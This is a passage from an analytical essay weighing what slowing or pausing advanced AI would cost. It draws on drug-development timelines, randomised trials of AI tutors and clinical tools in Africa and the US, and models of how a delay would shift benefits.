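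For pain and mental illness, poor biological models are a bigger problem than trial length. A rat cannot report that it feels hopeless or that its back aches, so animal tests are a poor guide to what will help people. Kimmitt and Vieira cite data for 2010 to 2017 in which 3 percent of drugs for the nervous system went from Phase 1 to the market, compared with 16 percent of drugs for infections. AI can't fix this problem by reasoning about the existing data, because much of the information it would need is missing.

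McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* makes a similar argument about single cells. Scientists still cannot reliably predict whether a plant gene will work in a bacterium, so they have to try it, and copying a gene into cells takes up to a week. When scientists removed one important gene from mice, about 40 percent died as newborns and the rest seemed normal. McCarty also quotes a researcher whose laboratory took six months to find out that a chemical from a rubber gasket had ruined an experiment. An AI would need good robots or human help to notice that kind of contamination.

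Another reason for doubt is that better tools did not make drug development cheaper in the past. McCarty notes that the price of reading a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. Over a longer period, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell about 80-fold, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Amodei could answer that laboratories had plenty of data but too few people clever enough to use it, an explanation nobody could test until recently.

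Some delays come from rules that governments could change today. Teslo reports that researchers spent 12 years trying to get bone density accepted as a substitute for fractures in osteoporosis trials, mainly because companies didn't pool their data and the official process was slow. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them, and industry leaders told her informally that this is about twice as fast as in the United States. Amodei also thinks bureaucracy slows trials. Powerful AI could help design a better system, but legislators and regulators would still have to adopt it.

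Amodei's forecast is more believable about what scientists will learn than about how soon patients will get relief. Within a decade of powerful AI arriving, scientists could plausibly understand depression and chronic pain far better than they do now, but most patients would probably have to wait several more years for the resulting treatments.

### Rentosertib and other AI-found drugs

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes it progressively harder to breathe. Insilico Medicine's software compared molecular data from patients' tissue, identified a protein called TNIK as a target, and designed a molecule to block it. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, this took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years.

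Testing has taken much longer. Phase 1 began in 2021. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that a later trial tested the drug in 71 patients at 21 Chinese sites, and that lung function improved more at higher doses. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, which it calls the first for a drug from generative AI. 中财网's *英矽智能rentosertib三期启动 全球首创AI药加速落地* (2026) reports that patients take the pill once a day for 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well.

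That would be eight or nine years after Phase 1 began, which is about the usual time. AI saved roughly three years at the start, but the drug has since moved through development at an ordinary pace.

As of October 2026, American regulators had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Early trials look promising, though, with 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs passing Phase 1 in a count by Jayatunga and colleagues, described in *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*. Only 4 of 10 passed Phase 2, about the same share as for other drugs. With so few drugs, the true Phase 2 rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent, so AI-discovered drugs could be much more likely to pass than other drugs, or less likely.

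A newer industry analysis, also of a fairly small set of drugs, found the same pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 percent of AI-enabled drugs at small companies passed Phase 1, a far higher share than for comparable drugs developed without AI. The AI-enabled drugs did no better in Phase 2, and too few had completed Phase 3 to judge. If 75 percent of all drugs passed Phase 1 and nothing else changed, Norstella's figure for the overall success rate would rise from 6.7 to about 10.6 percent, a useful gain that would still leave about nine in ten drugs failing.

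AI seems good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, which is mainly what Phase 1 tests. Phase 2 tests whether the chosen target matters in the disease. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that even the Phase 1 advantage may not be entirely due to AI, because most AI projects use familiar targets and chemistry with fewer surprises.

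Some AI-found drugs have already failed. *AI in Drug Discovery* lists a Recursion drug with limited benefit and a cancer programme that Exscientia stopped, and reports that BenevolentAI cut 30 percent of its staff after its lead drug disappointed. DSP-1181, an AI-designed drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, got no further than Phase 1. These drugs came from much weaker AI than today's, so their results are a poor guide to what the newest systems will find. Phase 2 results for drugs designed with the AI of late 2026 won't arrive until about 2032, unless trials speed up.

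### Missing knowledge and missing treatment

Better science would help most with back pain. In about nine out of ten patients, doctors cannot find a specific cause such as a fracture or an infection. Exercise and anti-inflammatory drugs help a little on average. In 2025 American regulators approved suzetrigine, a new kind of painkiller, for short-term pain. But in a Phase 2 trial on leg pain from an irritated nerve in the lower back, patients on the drug improved about as much as those on a placebo.

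No drug has clearly been shown to stop or reverse the joint damage caused by osteoarthritis, the most common form of arthritis. Surgeons can replace a worn hip or knee, usually with good results, but many patients in poor countries cannot get the operation. Rheumatoid arthritis, in which the immune system attacks the joints, is far more treatable. Methotrexate, an old and cheap drug, controls it in many patients, so the main obstacle for people who have never seen a specialist is access to treatment.

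Access is also the main obstacle for hearing loss. The World Health Organization estimates that fewer than one in five people who could benefit from a hearing aid use one. A farmer in Mozambique who cannot follow a conversation could hear much better with a hearing aid, which is decades-old technology. Regrowing the sensory cells that noise and age destroy would be better still, but scientists don't yet know how to do it.

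Triptans, which can stop a migraine attack, have been on sale since 1991 and are now cheap to make, but many people with migraine have never had a diagnosis, let alone a prescription. The newer CGRP drugs can prevent attacks, but they are expensive, and a large share of patients still get too little relief.

Treating depression better will require both more knowledge and wider access to care. In a large American trial, only about a third of patients recovered on the first drug they tried, and doctors still can't reliably predict who will respond to which treatment. A survey of 21 countries found that only about one in five people with depression in rich countries received even minimally adequate treatment, and one in 27 in poorer ones. A better antidepressant would soon help patients already in treatment, but most people without adequate treatment would first need a clinic, a diagnosis and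 a steady supply of pills.

### Fourteen years for HIV drugs

After approval, a company still has to make the drug, and someone has to pay for it. A factory can copy most pills for very little. Antibodies, such as several of the CGRP drugs, cost more to make because manufacturers grow them in tanks of living cells. Patents usually last 20 years from filing and often keep cheap copies off the market for a decade or so after launch.

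HIV treatment is a well-documented example of how long poor countries can wait for new medicines. From 1996, combinations of three drugs made HIV a manageable chronic illness in rich countries, but they cost about $10,000 a year. In 2001 an Indian manufacturer offered a combination for $350 a year. Even so, the World Health Organization counted only around 400,000 people in developing countries taking the drugs at the end of 2003, some 7 percent of those who needed them. Donors later paid for clinics and drugs on a huge scale, and at the end of 2010, 14 years after the breakthrough, treatment reached 47 percent of those eligible in low- and middle-income countries.

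Amodei argues that people generally get to use new medicines once they exist. The history of HIV treatment supports this over the long run, but not his guess that half of AI's health benefits might reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. HIV treatment also had campaigners and billions of dollars in aid behind it, and back pain and depression have attracted nothing comparable.

If the painkiller from the earlier example reached rich countries in mid-2036 and then spread as quickly as HIV drugs did, about half of the patients in poorer countries would have it by 2050. Tenfold faster design would have saved those patients four years, and halving their 14-year wait after the drug reached rich countries would save them seven.

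## What have trials of AI for poor and sick people found?

A school or clinic can start using a chatbot as soon as it has a device and an internet connection, whereas a new drug takes years to reach patients. Researchers have tested AI with students, health workers, shopkeepers and farmers in poor countries. In the best of these studies, they chose at random who got the AI, so the two groups differed only by chance at the start. AI tutors raised test scores in Nigeria and Sierra Leone. AI advice improved clinicians' notes in Kenya, but it is unclear whether patients became healthier as a result. An AI business adviser helped strong firms but harmed weak ones.

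### AI tutors in three school systems

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Port Loko, a district of Sierra Leone. Half of the maths classes used Gemini, Google's AI, in two of their four weekly lessons, and the other half had ordinary lessons. Teachers set the topic and wrote the opening questions, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what it had learned. Gemini mostly asked guiding questions and rarely gave solutions.

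After eight weeks, students in the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher in maths than the others, a gain that would lift a student from the middle of the class to the 60th percentile. Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The figure is high partly because students there usually improve by only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year.

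The true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was also testing its own product, although an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing who had used Gemini. Students took the final test soon after the lessons ended, so the trial doesn't show whether the gains lasted.

An earlier trial in Nigeria had a similar result. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*) offered students in nine public schools in Benin City twelve 90-minute English sessions after school. The students, typically 15 years old, used a free version of Microsoft Copilot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Those who won a place scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English at the end, and 0.21 higher in their school's own exam, which covered the whole year's material.

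However, only 64 percent of the 657 students with a place and 50 percent of the 671 without one took the final test, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. De Simone and colleagues still found a positive effect after allowing for the missing students, but the effect on the overall score fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when they left out the largest school. The programme also gave students up to 18 extra hours of supervised English, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time. The Sierra Leone trial is a better test of the AI itself because Gemini replaced ordinary lessons there.

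De Simone and colleagues calculate that a full school year of sessions could raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations. This is hard to believe, because students would have to make at least six years of ordinary progress in one year, and because they assume that the seventieth session would help as much as the tenth.

AI tutoring did much less in an American trial. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed struggling students in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. In some grades, students spent their daily remedial sessions doing Khan Academy's online maths exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, while other grades kept their usual remedial lessons. The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what one would expect from the exercises without the AI.

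Nearly every student tried Khanmigo, but few used it regularly. The typical student sent it a message in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a maths question or a step of reasoning, and some students asked for jokes or an essay on the history of pizza. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem in two American trials of an AI reading platform. Nearly half of the children who worked without a human tutor never used the platform, even though their schools had set aside time for it.

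### Better notes and healthier patients

Kenya has few doctors, so clinical officers with three years of training and an internship provide much of its primary care. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave some of its clinical officers a tool called AI Consult, which checks their notes as they type. A green signal means the tool found no problem, yellow comes with advice, and red comes with a warning that the clinician must read before continuing.

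Researchers have published several studies of AI Consult, two of them large. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study run by Penda and OpenAI staff, covered 39,849 visits and compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a later trial, smaller but randomised, that focused on patients' health. It split 103 clinical officers into two groups and followed 9,347 of their patients for two weeks. Other researchers tested a similar tool in Kano, in northern Nigeria.

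| Study | Effect on clinicians' work | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Penda and OpenAI's own study | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | 3.8% not feeling better, compared with 4.3% without AI; possibly chance |
| Penda, randomised trial | Better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes | Treatment failed for 2.2%, compared with 2.0% without AI; unclear after adjustment |
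| Kano | Better notes, but little or no improvement according to doctors who saw the patients | Not measured |

The raw figures from the randomised trial make the AI look slightly harmful, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic saw 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI Consult reduced the odds of treatment failure by 23 percent. The plausible range runs from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase, so it is unclear from the trial whether patients benefited.

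Treatment failed too rarely for the trial to give a clear answer. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimated that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. A simple trial of that size would be roughly large enough to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2.0 to 1.8 percent.

Two weeks is also too short to detect some benefits. NPR describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whose clinician thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. She says she would otherwise have sent him home. If she had, and his cold had cleared up within two weeks, a trial like Penda's could have counted his visit as a success even though she had missed the defect.

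*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-assisted care in Kano with the judgement of doctors who had seen the same patients. In 660 visits to two private clinics, a health worker talked to the patient, wrote a treatment plan and revised it after reading comments from an AI. A doctor then examined the patient separately and later rated the original and revised plans. Because of a software error, early ratings were not properly blind, so the comparison of ratings uses only 491 visits. For ethical reasons, nobody treated a patient on the AI's advice, so the study could not measure how the advice affected health.

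The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients and liked the advice. Academic doctors who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. With AI, health workers ordered fewer laboratory tests for malaria that came back negative, but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

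The Kano results cast some doubt on the lower error rates at Penda, because reviewers there also judged care from the notes. If a health worker never asks how long a cough has lasted, AI can improve the notes and everyone can still miss that the patient has tuberculosis. AI Consult may do better than the Kano tool because its alerts appear during the visit, when the clinician can still ask another question. Even so, a drop in the errors reviewers find in notes is weak evidence that patients are better off.

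### A business adviser on WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested AI advice on 640 Kenyan business owners, who ran anything from farms to internet cafés. Half could ask an AI adviser questions on WhatsApp. The others got ordinary business guides from the International Labour Organization, according to Columbia Business School.

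The adviser had no effect on average. But Otis and colleagues found that owners whose businesses were already doing well performed about 15 percent better with it, while those with struggling businesses performed about 8 percent worse. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. A later summary, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2026), explains that weaker owners followed generic or misleading suggestions. For example, a struggling café that follows advice to cut its prices can attract more customers and still lose money.

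The trial's main weakness is that both the gain and the loss come from splitting a fairly small sample. Small businesses' profits vary a lot from month to month, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, the trial does not support the idea that cheap AI advice would make most small businesses more profitable.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Many Indian farmers have to buy seed and choose their crops before they know when the monsoon will arrive. If they sow after the first showers and the rain then stops, they can lose the seed. In 2025 the Indian government texted AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, according to Precision Development, a nonprofit that advises farmers by phone. The texts arrived two to four weeks before the monsoon. The system correctly predicted a 20-day pause in the monsoon's advance across the country.

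Researchers randomised how the forecasts were delivered in one state, Odisha. But the best evidence on how farmers use a forecast comes from an earlier trial in about 250 villages, described by the University of Chicago. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they expected planted less land, and those who received good news invested more in their crops.

J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports that the forecast in that trial came from Germany's Potsdam Institute, which could predict the monsoon's arrival about 40 days ahead. When researchers checked the method against the past fifty years, it was right about 73 percent of the time. The trial did not use the AI system of 2025, so it shows that farmers act on a good forecast, but not how much AI adds to forecasting.

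EPIC India reports a World Bank finding that advance forecasts saved some farmers in the state of Telangana up to $560, though the average could be much lower. The economist Michael Kremer estimates that AI forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends, according to Precision Development. No trial has measured that return, but the low cost of text messages makes it more plausible. If a season's messages cost two cents per farmer, the average farmer would have to gain only $2 for the return to reach $100 per dollar.

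### Finding poor people through their phones

When the pandemic hit in 2020, Togo's government wanted to send cash to poor people but had no register of who they were. Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues trained software to estimate how poor each person was from mobile-phone records of their calls, texts and data use. The government and the charity GiveDirectly used the estimates to choose recipients in the poorest districts.

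The researchers used household surveys to compare this method with others, and published the results in *Nature* in 2022. The phone method wrongly left out 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than choosing recipients by where they lived, which was the main alternative at the time. It left out 9 to 35 percent more than a full register of households would have.

This study tested accuracy, not whether people ended up better off. The cash provided the benefit, and the software helped more of it reach poor people. The software could not find people who did not use a phone, who probably include many of the very poorest.

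### Why stronger students and businesses gained more

In both African school trials, the students who were already ahead gained most. Google's figures imply that a student in Sierra Leone who began one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while one who began equally far below average gained about 0.06. In Nigeria, students from better-off families also gained more. For many of the poorer students, the sessions were among their first times using a computer. Girls in Nigeria seemed to gain more than boys, but that may be due to a single girls' school that had been doing badly. Oreopoulos and Low found no clear difference between stronger and weaker students in Tennessee, though their estimates were imprecise.

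AI does not always help the most capable people most. In the call-centre experiment that Fan and Nguyen cite, inexperienced staff benefited most. *Verified, not generated* (2026) suggests that who benefits most depends on how much judgement the user has to supply. A call-centre worker gets a suggested reply to a familiar complaint, but a shopkeeper who asks how to raise profits has to work out which of several ideas suits the shop. If so, people with the least education and experience would benefit more from AI that gives them a reliable answer than from AI that gives them options.

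These trials also missed many of the people with the greatest need, such as children who have left school and families who live a day's walk from a clinic. The Nigerian schools were chosen because they had computer labs, the clinics in Nairobi and Kano were private, and the Kenyan business owners could use WhatsApp.

### Teachers, monitors and power cuts

In Benin City, power cuts and internet failures were common, and many students had trouble creating accounts in the first weeks. The trial in Sierra Leone avoided some of these problems because every school had a monitor who charged the tablets and fixed technical faults. In the Gemini classes, 69% of students used Gemini for at least the intended 12 hours. If a government gave tablets to thousands of schools without such help, students would probably use them less.

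Teachers mattered at least as much. In Sierra Leone, students used Gemini because it was part of the lesson, while in Tennessee they could finish their exercises without writing to Khanmigo. The rules for using the AI also matter. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that guided students, as a tutor would, avoided this harm.

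Good supervision can also help without AI. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, studied 83 government boarding schools in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh. All had Khan Academy, and the experiment tested closer support for using it.

Clinicians at Penda's clinics had to press a button to use the first version of AI Consult, and they used it in only about 60 percent of visits. Penda made the next version run automatically, and the reduction in errors grew after managers began encouraging staff to use it.

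### Would a more capable model do better?

None of these trials compared a weak AI model with a strong one. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks of the Sierra Leone trial, but students took no test at the changeover, so nobody can separate the effects of the two. The Nigerian students gained about as much from the much older GPT-4, but the countries, subjects and hours of teaching were different, so this shows little about whether stronger models help more.

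AI can answer medical questions very well without helping patients much. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* reports that AI models gave better answers than clinicians to written medical questions, even in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. Each answer cost less than one five-hundredth as much as a clinician's.

In the clinics, much of the difficulty came from what people told the AI and how they used its advice. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts at Penda judged 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed the advice in only about 20 percent of cases. Health workers in Kano followed about a third of the AI's recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the AI the symptoms that the doctor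 had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

More accurate advice alone might therefore have changed little in these clinics, but a more capable system could do different work. Jonathan Chen, a medical researcher at Stanford who was not involved in the Penda trial, told NPR that AI could draft notes, giving clinicians time for more patients, or talk to patients itself. The trials described here tested AI as an aid to teachers, clinicians and business owners, so they provide little evidence about AI that could do a doctor's whole job in a village that has no doctor.

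### The price of a better score or a safer visit

The best comparison of benefits with time spent comes from education. The table shows how many standard deviations students' scores rose for each hour they spent on a programme.

| Programme | Gain per hour |
|---|---|
| English with Copilot, Nigeria | 0.021 |
| Maths with Gemini, Sierra Leone | 0.016 |
| Khan Academy with Khanmigo, Tennessee | 0.007 |
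| Khan Academy without AI, United States | 0.005–0.009 |

Students gained two to three times as much per hour in the African trials as in Tennessee, but weak ordinary teaching in the African schools may explain part of the difference. Software made years before chatbots could teach has also worked well in poor countries. De Simone and colleagues cite an after-school programme in India that used software to match lessons to each student's level and raised maths scores by 0.37 standard deviations in four and a half months.

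De Simone and colleagues estimate that $100 spent on the Nigerian programme produced as much learning as 3.2 years of ordinary schooling, which would make it one of the cheapest known ways to improve learning. But the schools already had computers, and a school that had to buy them and a reliable power supply would get less for its money.

In Tennessee, Khan Academy with Khanmigo cost about $15 per student per year, or roughly $20 to $25 for each tenth of a standard deviation gained in test scores. Most of that gain probably came from the exercises rather than from Khanmigo. Intensive human tutoring raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations a year but costs several thousand dollars. At $3,000 for a gain of 0.3, each tenth costs $1,000. Students who need to catch up quickly would still learn more in a year from a human tutor.

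AI Consult cost four cents per patient in computing charges, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. Agweyu and colleagues' central estimate is that it prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If that is right, computing cost $8 per failure prevented. If the true effect is zero, the tool may still save money, but it doesn't make patients healthier.

Clinics also have proven ways to improve care without AI. Before Penda adopted chatbots, it programmed its record system to remind clinicians of the guidelines for common conditions. Together with other efforts to improve care, the reminders raised the share of visits that followed the guidelines from 40 percent to more than 90 percent within a year. In a large randomised trial in Nigeria that Abaluck and colleagues cite, adding one doctor to a public clinic significantly improved patients' health. AI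 advice costs far less than a doctor, at four cents a patient, but it has not yet matched that result.

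## How much of the gain would slower or narrower AI deliver anyway?

If AI is delayed, people lose only the benefits they could not have got some other way. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* calls these the "unique benefits" of the riskier kinds of AI. Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity, and he supports restraint where safety requires it. The unique benefits are what remains of the promised gain after subtracting what people would get from the AI they already have, from narrow AI, and from advanced AI that arrives a year or two late.

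### If today's models were the last

Suppose governments stopped the training of better models tomorrow but let everyone keep using the existing ones. People would go on finding uses for them for years. Korinek and colleagues estimated that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 percent of American work and that people used it for only 1.4 percent, for a total productivity gain of roughly 0.3 percent. If people used the same models for the whole 14 percent, and saved as much on each task as they do now, the gain would be ten times as large:

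0.3% × (14 ÷ 1.4) = 3%

That equals about a year and a half of ordinary American growth. It is nearly twice the gain in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario for 2030, a little over a third of the gain in their substantial scenario, and less than a tenth of the gain in their extreme one. A halt would therefore cost Americans very little income by 2030 if AI was heading for the modest scenario, but today's models could make up only a small part of the loss if it was heading for the extreme one.

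The 3 percent figure probably understates what existing AI could eventually do. Models have improved since the middle of the year, and companies can give an unchanged model more work by connecting it to their files, software and machines. But this takes time. In 1899, 17 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached about half around 1919, after owners had rebuilt factories to suit them. The motors also improved in those years, which a frozen AI model would not.

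Some people expect far more from frozen AI. In one online debate about pausing, a participant guessed that economic growth would pass 5 percent a year even if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, because such models would be clever enough to run robots. Manufacturers might start mass-producing robots sooner, since they would have no reason to wait for next year's model before choosing a design. The participant expected robots to take over at least a tenth of manual labour by 2030 despite a pause. An opponent was confident that this would not happen with or without a pause, and added that most pause proposals would limit the supply of chips, which robot makers also need because they train robots partly in simulations. A tenth by 2030 looks far too high, but over twenty years robots running on old models could matter much more than chatbots.

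The price of existing AI would probably keep falling. Stanford University's *AI Index* found that using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, became about 280 times cheaper between late 2022 and late 2024. Better chips account for part of the fall. Much of the rest came from training small models to match older large ones, and a strict halt might forbid some of that training.

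A halt could also free people and chips to spread existing AI. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes how a single frontier company could pause. It would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and move the staff to safety research and products instead of firing them. Chips that had been training new models could serve customers. This might free a lot of chips, since Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent more in 2024 on computing for research and training than on running its products.

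Poor countries have even more catching up to do with existing AI. In many of the poorest, use of today's models could grow more than tenfold before it matched the level in some rich countries. Only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online, according to the International Telecommunication Union, and a better model wouldn't help the rest until they got a connection. In the trials in schools and clinics, power cuts and unread warnings often mattered more than the quality of the AI. So for the first few years of a halt, the poorest people would probably lose less than office workers in rich countries.

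People in poor countries could lose much more from a delay later on. In Latham-Proença's model, their incomes end up nearly three times as high as they would without AI because machines take over most physical work. Giving more people AI advice by phone will not produce that gain.

### Tools that do one job

Developers could keep improving narrow AI during a halt on general systems, and some of it is already very good. Finding a protein's shape used to take a scientist months or years in the laboratory. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold usually predicts it within minutes, and since 2022 its free database has offered more than 200 million predictions. Patients have benefited much less than researchers have so far, because a protein's shape is only one of many things a researcher has to know before making a drug.

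Weather forecasts reach people faster because they don't need clinical trials. In 2023 GraphCast, also from Google DeepMind, produced a ten-day forecast for the whole world in under a minute. It beat the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on about 90 percent of the measures compared. In 2025 the centre began running its own AI model alongside the physics-based one. That year India's government also texted farmers monsoon forecasts from AI weather models.

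Narrow AI can also read medical images and help find drugs. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has accepted software as a replacement for human readers of chest X-rays when screening adults for tuberculosis, which helps most where there are no radiologists. Researchers at MIT trained a program on about 2,300 molecules, and in 2020 it identified halicin, once a candidate diabetes drug, as an antibiotic. Halicin cleared resistant infections in mice but still has to pass human trials.

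The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, wants developers to build much more "tool AI". As Carlsmith describes it, Aguirre's 2025 proposal is to build such tools and give up AI systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. AlphaFold is highly capable, but it does only one job and does not act on its own. A driverless car acts on its own but can only drive. An ordinary chatbot can discuss almost anything but responds only when prompted.

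Carlsmith thinks there may be a wide range of safer designs that could in principle provide many of the same benefits. But he guesses that the trade-offs will be worse than Aguirre hopes, and he wants advocates of restraint to admit them.

AlphaFold's history gives some reason to agree with him. It learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over half a century, and GraphCast learned from 39 years of weather records. Nobody has a comparable collection for depression or back pain. To build one, someone would have to decide what to measure, recruit the patients and notice when a result looked wrong. A general system might do much of that work itself, but a narrow one can't be trained until people have done it.

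Narrow tools also speed up only one step at a time. In the earlier painkiller example, AI made designing the drug ten times faster, but patients still waited about nine and a half years. A general system might also plan the trials, prepare the application and run the factory. The forecasts of 30 percent growth in the wider economy likewise depend on AI taking over nearly all tasks, including managing firms and doing research. Developers could try to build a separate tool for each task, but people would still have to pass work between tools, and the hours they spent doing so would limit output, as human hours did in the house-building example.

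Narrow AI depends on general AI in other ways. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, came from research on machine translation, and AlphaFold's developers borrowed from that design. Spending on general AI also pays for faster chips that biologists and forecasters then use. If work on general AI halted, they would keep everything invented so far but lose much of what would have come next.

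A rule that stops only general systems is hard to write. ESM3, a 2024 model for designing proteins, took slightly more than 10^24 operations to train, just over the limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. AlphaFold 2 took hundreds of times fewer. Regulators could exempt models like ESM3, but they would have to judge each large model by what it does rather than by its size.

Narrow AI is a good substitute for general AI where people need a prediction and somebody has already collected the data. A farmer who needs a rain forecast might lose almost nothing if development of general AI stopped. Someone with chronic back pain would lose more, because scientists don't yet know what causes most of it. Better protein models would not replace what general AI could do for a family that is poor because wages are low throughout its area.

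### What a delay of a year or two would move

Pacing AI development would delay the most capable systems, though Amodei expects that progress "will still seem fast". How much patients and workers would lose from the delay depends on what else must happen before they benefit.

Some benefits are limited by AI's capability, so delaying AI delays them by the same amount. Others are limited by trials, construction, law or slow adoption. A delay to AI may hardly affect these, but that depends on whether these steps can begin before the AI is ready, as well as on how long they take.

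Take a downstream stage that always lasts eight years. Let c be the number of years from the start of 2027 until AI can do its part, and D the delay. If the downstream stage can begin only when the AI has finished, the benefit arrives after

c + D + 8 years.

If the downstream work starts now and goes on whether or not the AI is ready, the benefit arrives after

max(c + D, 8) years,

which means whichever of the two takes longer. The table assumes that AI would be ready in two years without a delay.

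| Delay to AI | AI first, then eight years of work | Eight years of work starting now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2037 | 2035 |
| 1 year | 2038 | 2035 |
| 2 years | 2039 | 2035 |
| 5 years | 2042 | 2035 |
| 10 years | 2047 | 2039 |

A new painkiller belongs in the middle column. Nobody can test a drug before it exists, so a two-year delay to the AI that designs it makes patients wait two more years, however long the trials take. Because trials take eight years, nobody would feel that loss before 2037.

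A government that is connecting its rural clinics to the power grid belongs in the last column. If the work will finish in 2035, the clinics can't use an AI doctor before then, so a delay of six years or less doesn't affect their patients. A ten-year delay would make those patients wait four years longer for an AI doctor.

Advanced AI might also speed up the downstream work. Suppose it halved the construction time remaining when it arrived. Without a delay, six of the eight years would remain and AI would cut them to three, so the clinics would open in 2032. With a two-year delay, four years would remain and AI would cut them to two, so the clinics would open in 2033, one year later. Optimists such as Amodei, who expect AI to remove many of the bottlenecks, should therefore expect a larger loss from delay than the last column suggests.

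Most real benefits lie somewhere between the two columns. Suppose a drug company can afford to test ten drugs a year and already has forty waiting. It will test ten next year whether or not AI proposes more. Until the backlog runs out, patients lose only the difference in quality between the AI's drugs and the drugs tested instead. That loss could still be large if the AI's drugs were much better.

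| Benefit | What people are waiting for | Likely effect of a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Better advice from a chatbot, for people already online | More capable AI | Improvements come two years late; current advice stays |
| A new drug for chronic pain | A discovery, then trials | About two years late |
| Robots in rich countries' factories | More capable AI, then construction | Up to two years late |
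| Robots in very poor countries | Cheap machines, power, loans and skills | Anything from almost none to more than two years |
| Hearing aids and cheap migraine pills | Money, clinics and a diagnosis | Almost none |
| Cash for people in extreme poverty | Willing donors | Almost none |

The last two rows include some of the cheapest ways to help people alive today. A pause in AI would not delay them, and faster AI might not bring them sooner.

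The same slow trials also limit what existing and narrow AI could do for patients during a delay. They are one reason Bostrom doubts that AI just short of human level would quickly bring big falls in death rates. If today's AI found a better antidepressant in the first month of a two-year pause, the pause would end long before most patients could take it. The discovery would still reduce what they lost from a later delay, as the ordinary drug did for the woman in the example at the start.

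With a one- or two-year delay, most of the loss would therefore come in the 2030s and later, among people who need new treatments or who would share in a boom, and very little would come during the delay itself. But Lifland and his colleagues want many years of slowdown, and over that length of time downstream work does much less to limit the loss. By 2039 the clinics in the example would have had power for four years and would still have no AI doctor.

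### Would a pause ever end?

All these calculations assume that a two-year delay lasts two years. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period in which investors lose interest. On this account, only steadily cheaper computing and rapidly growing investment drive AI progress. Investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, so it would be hard to restart once it stopped, leaving only cheaper computing to drive progress.

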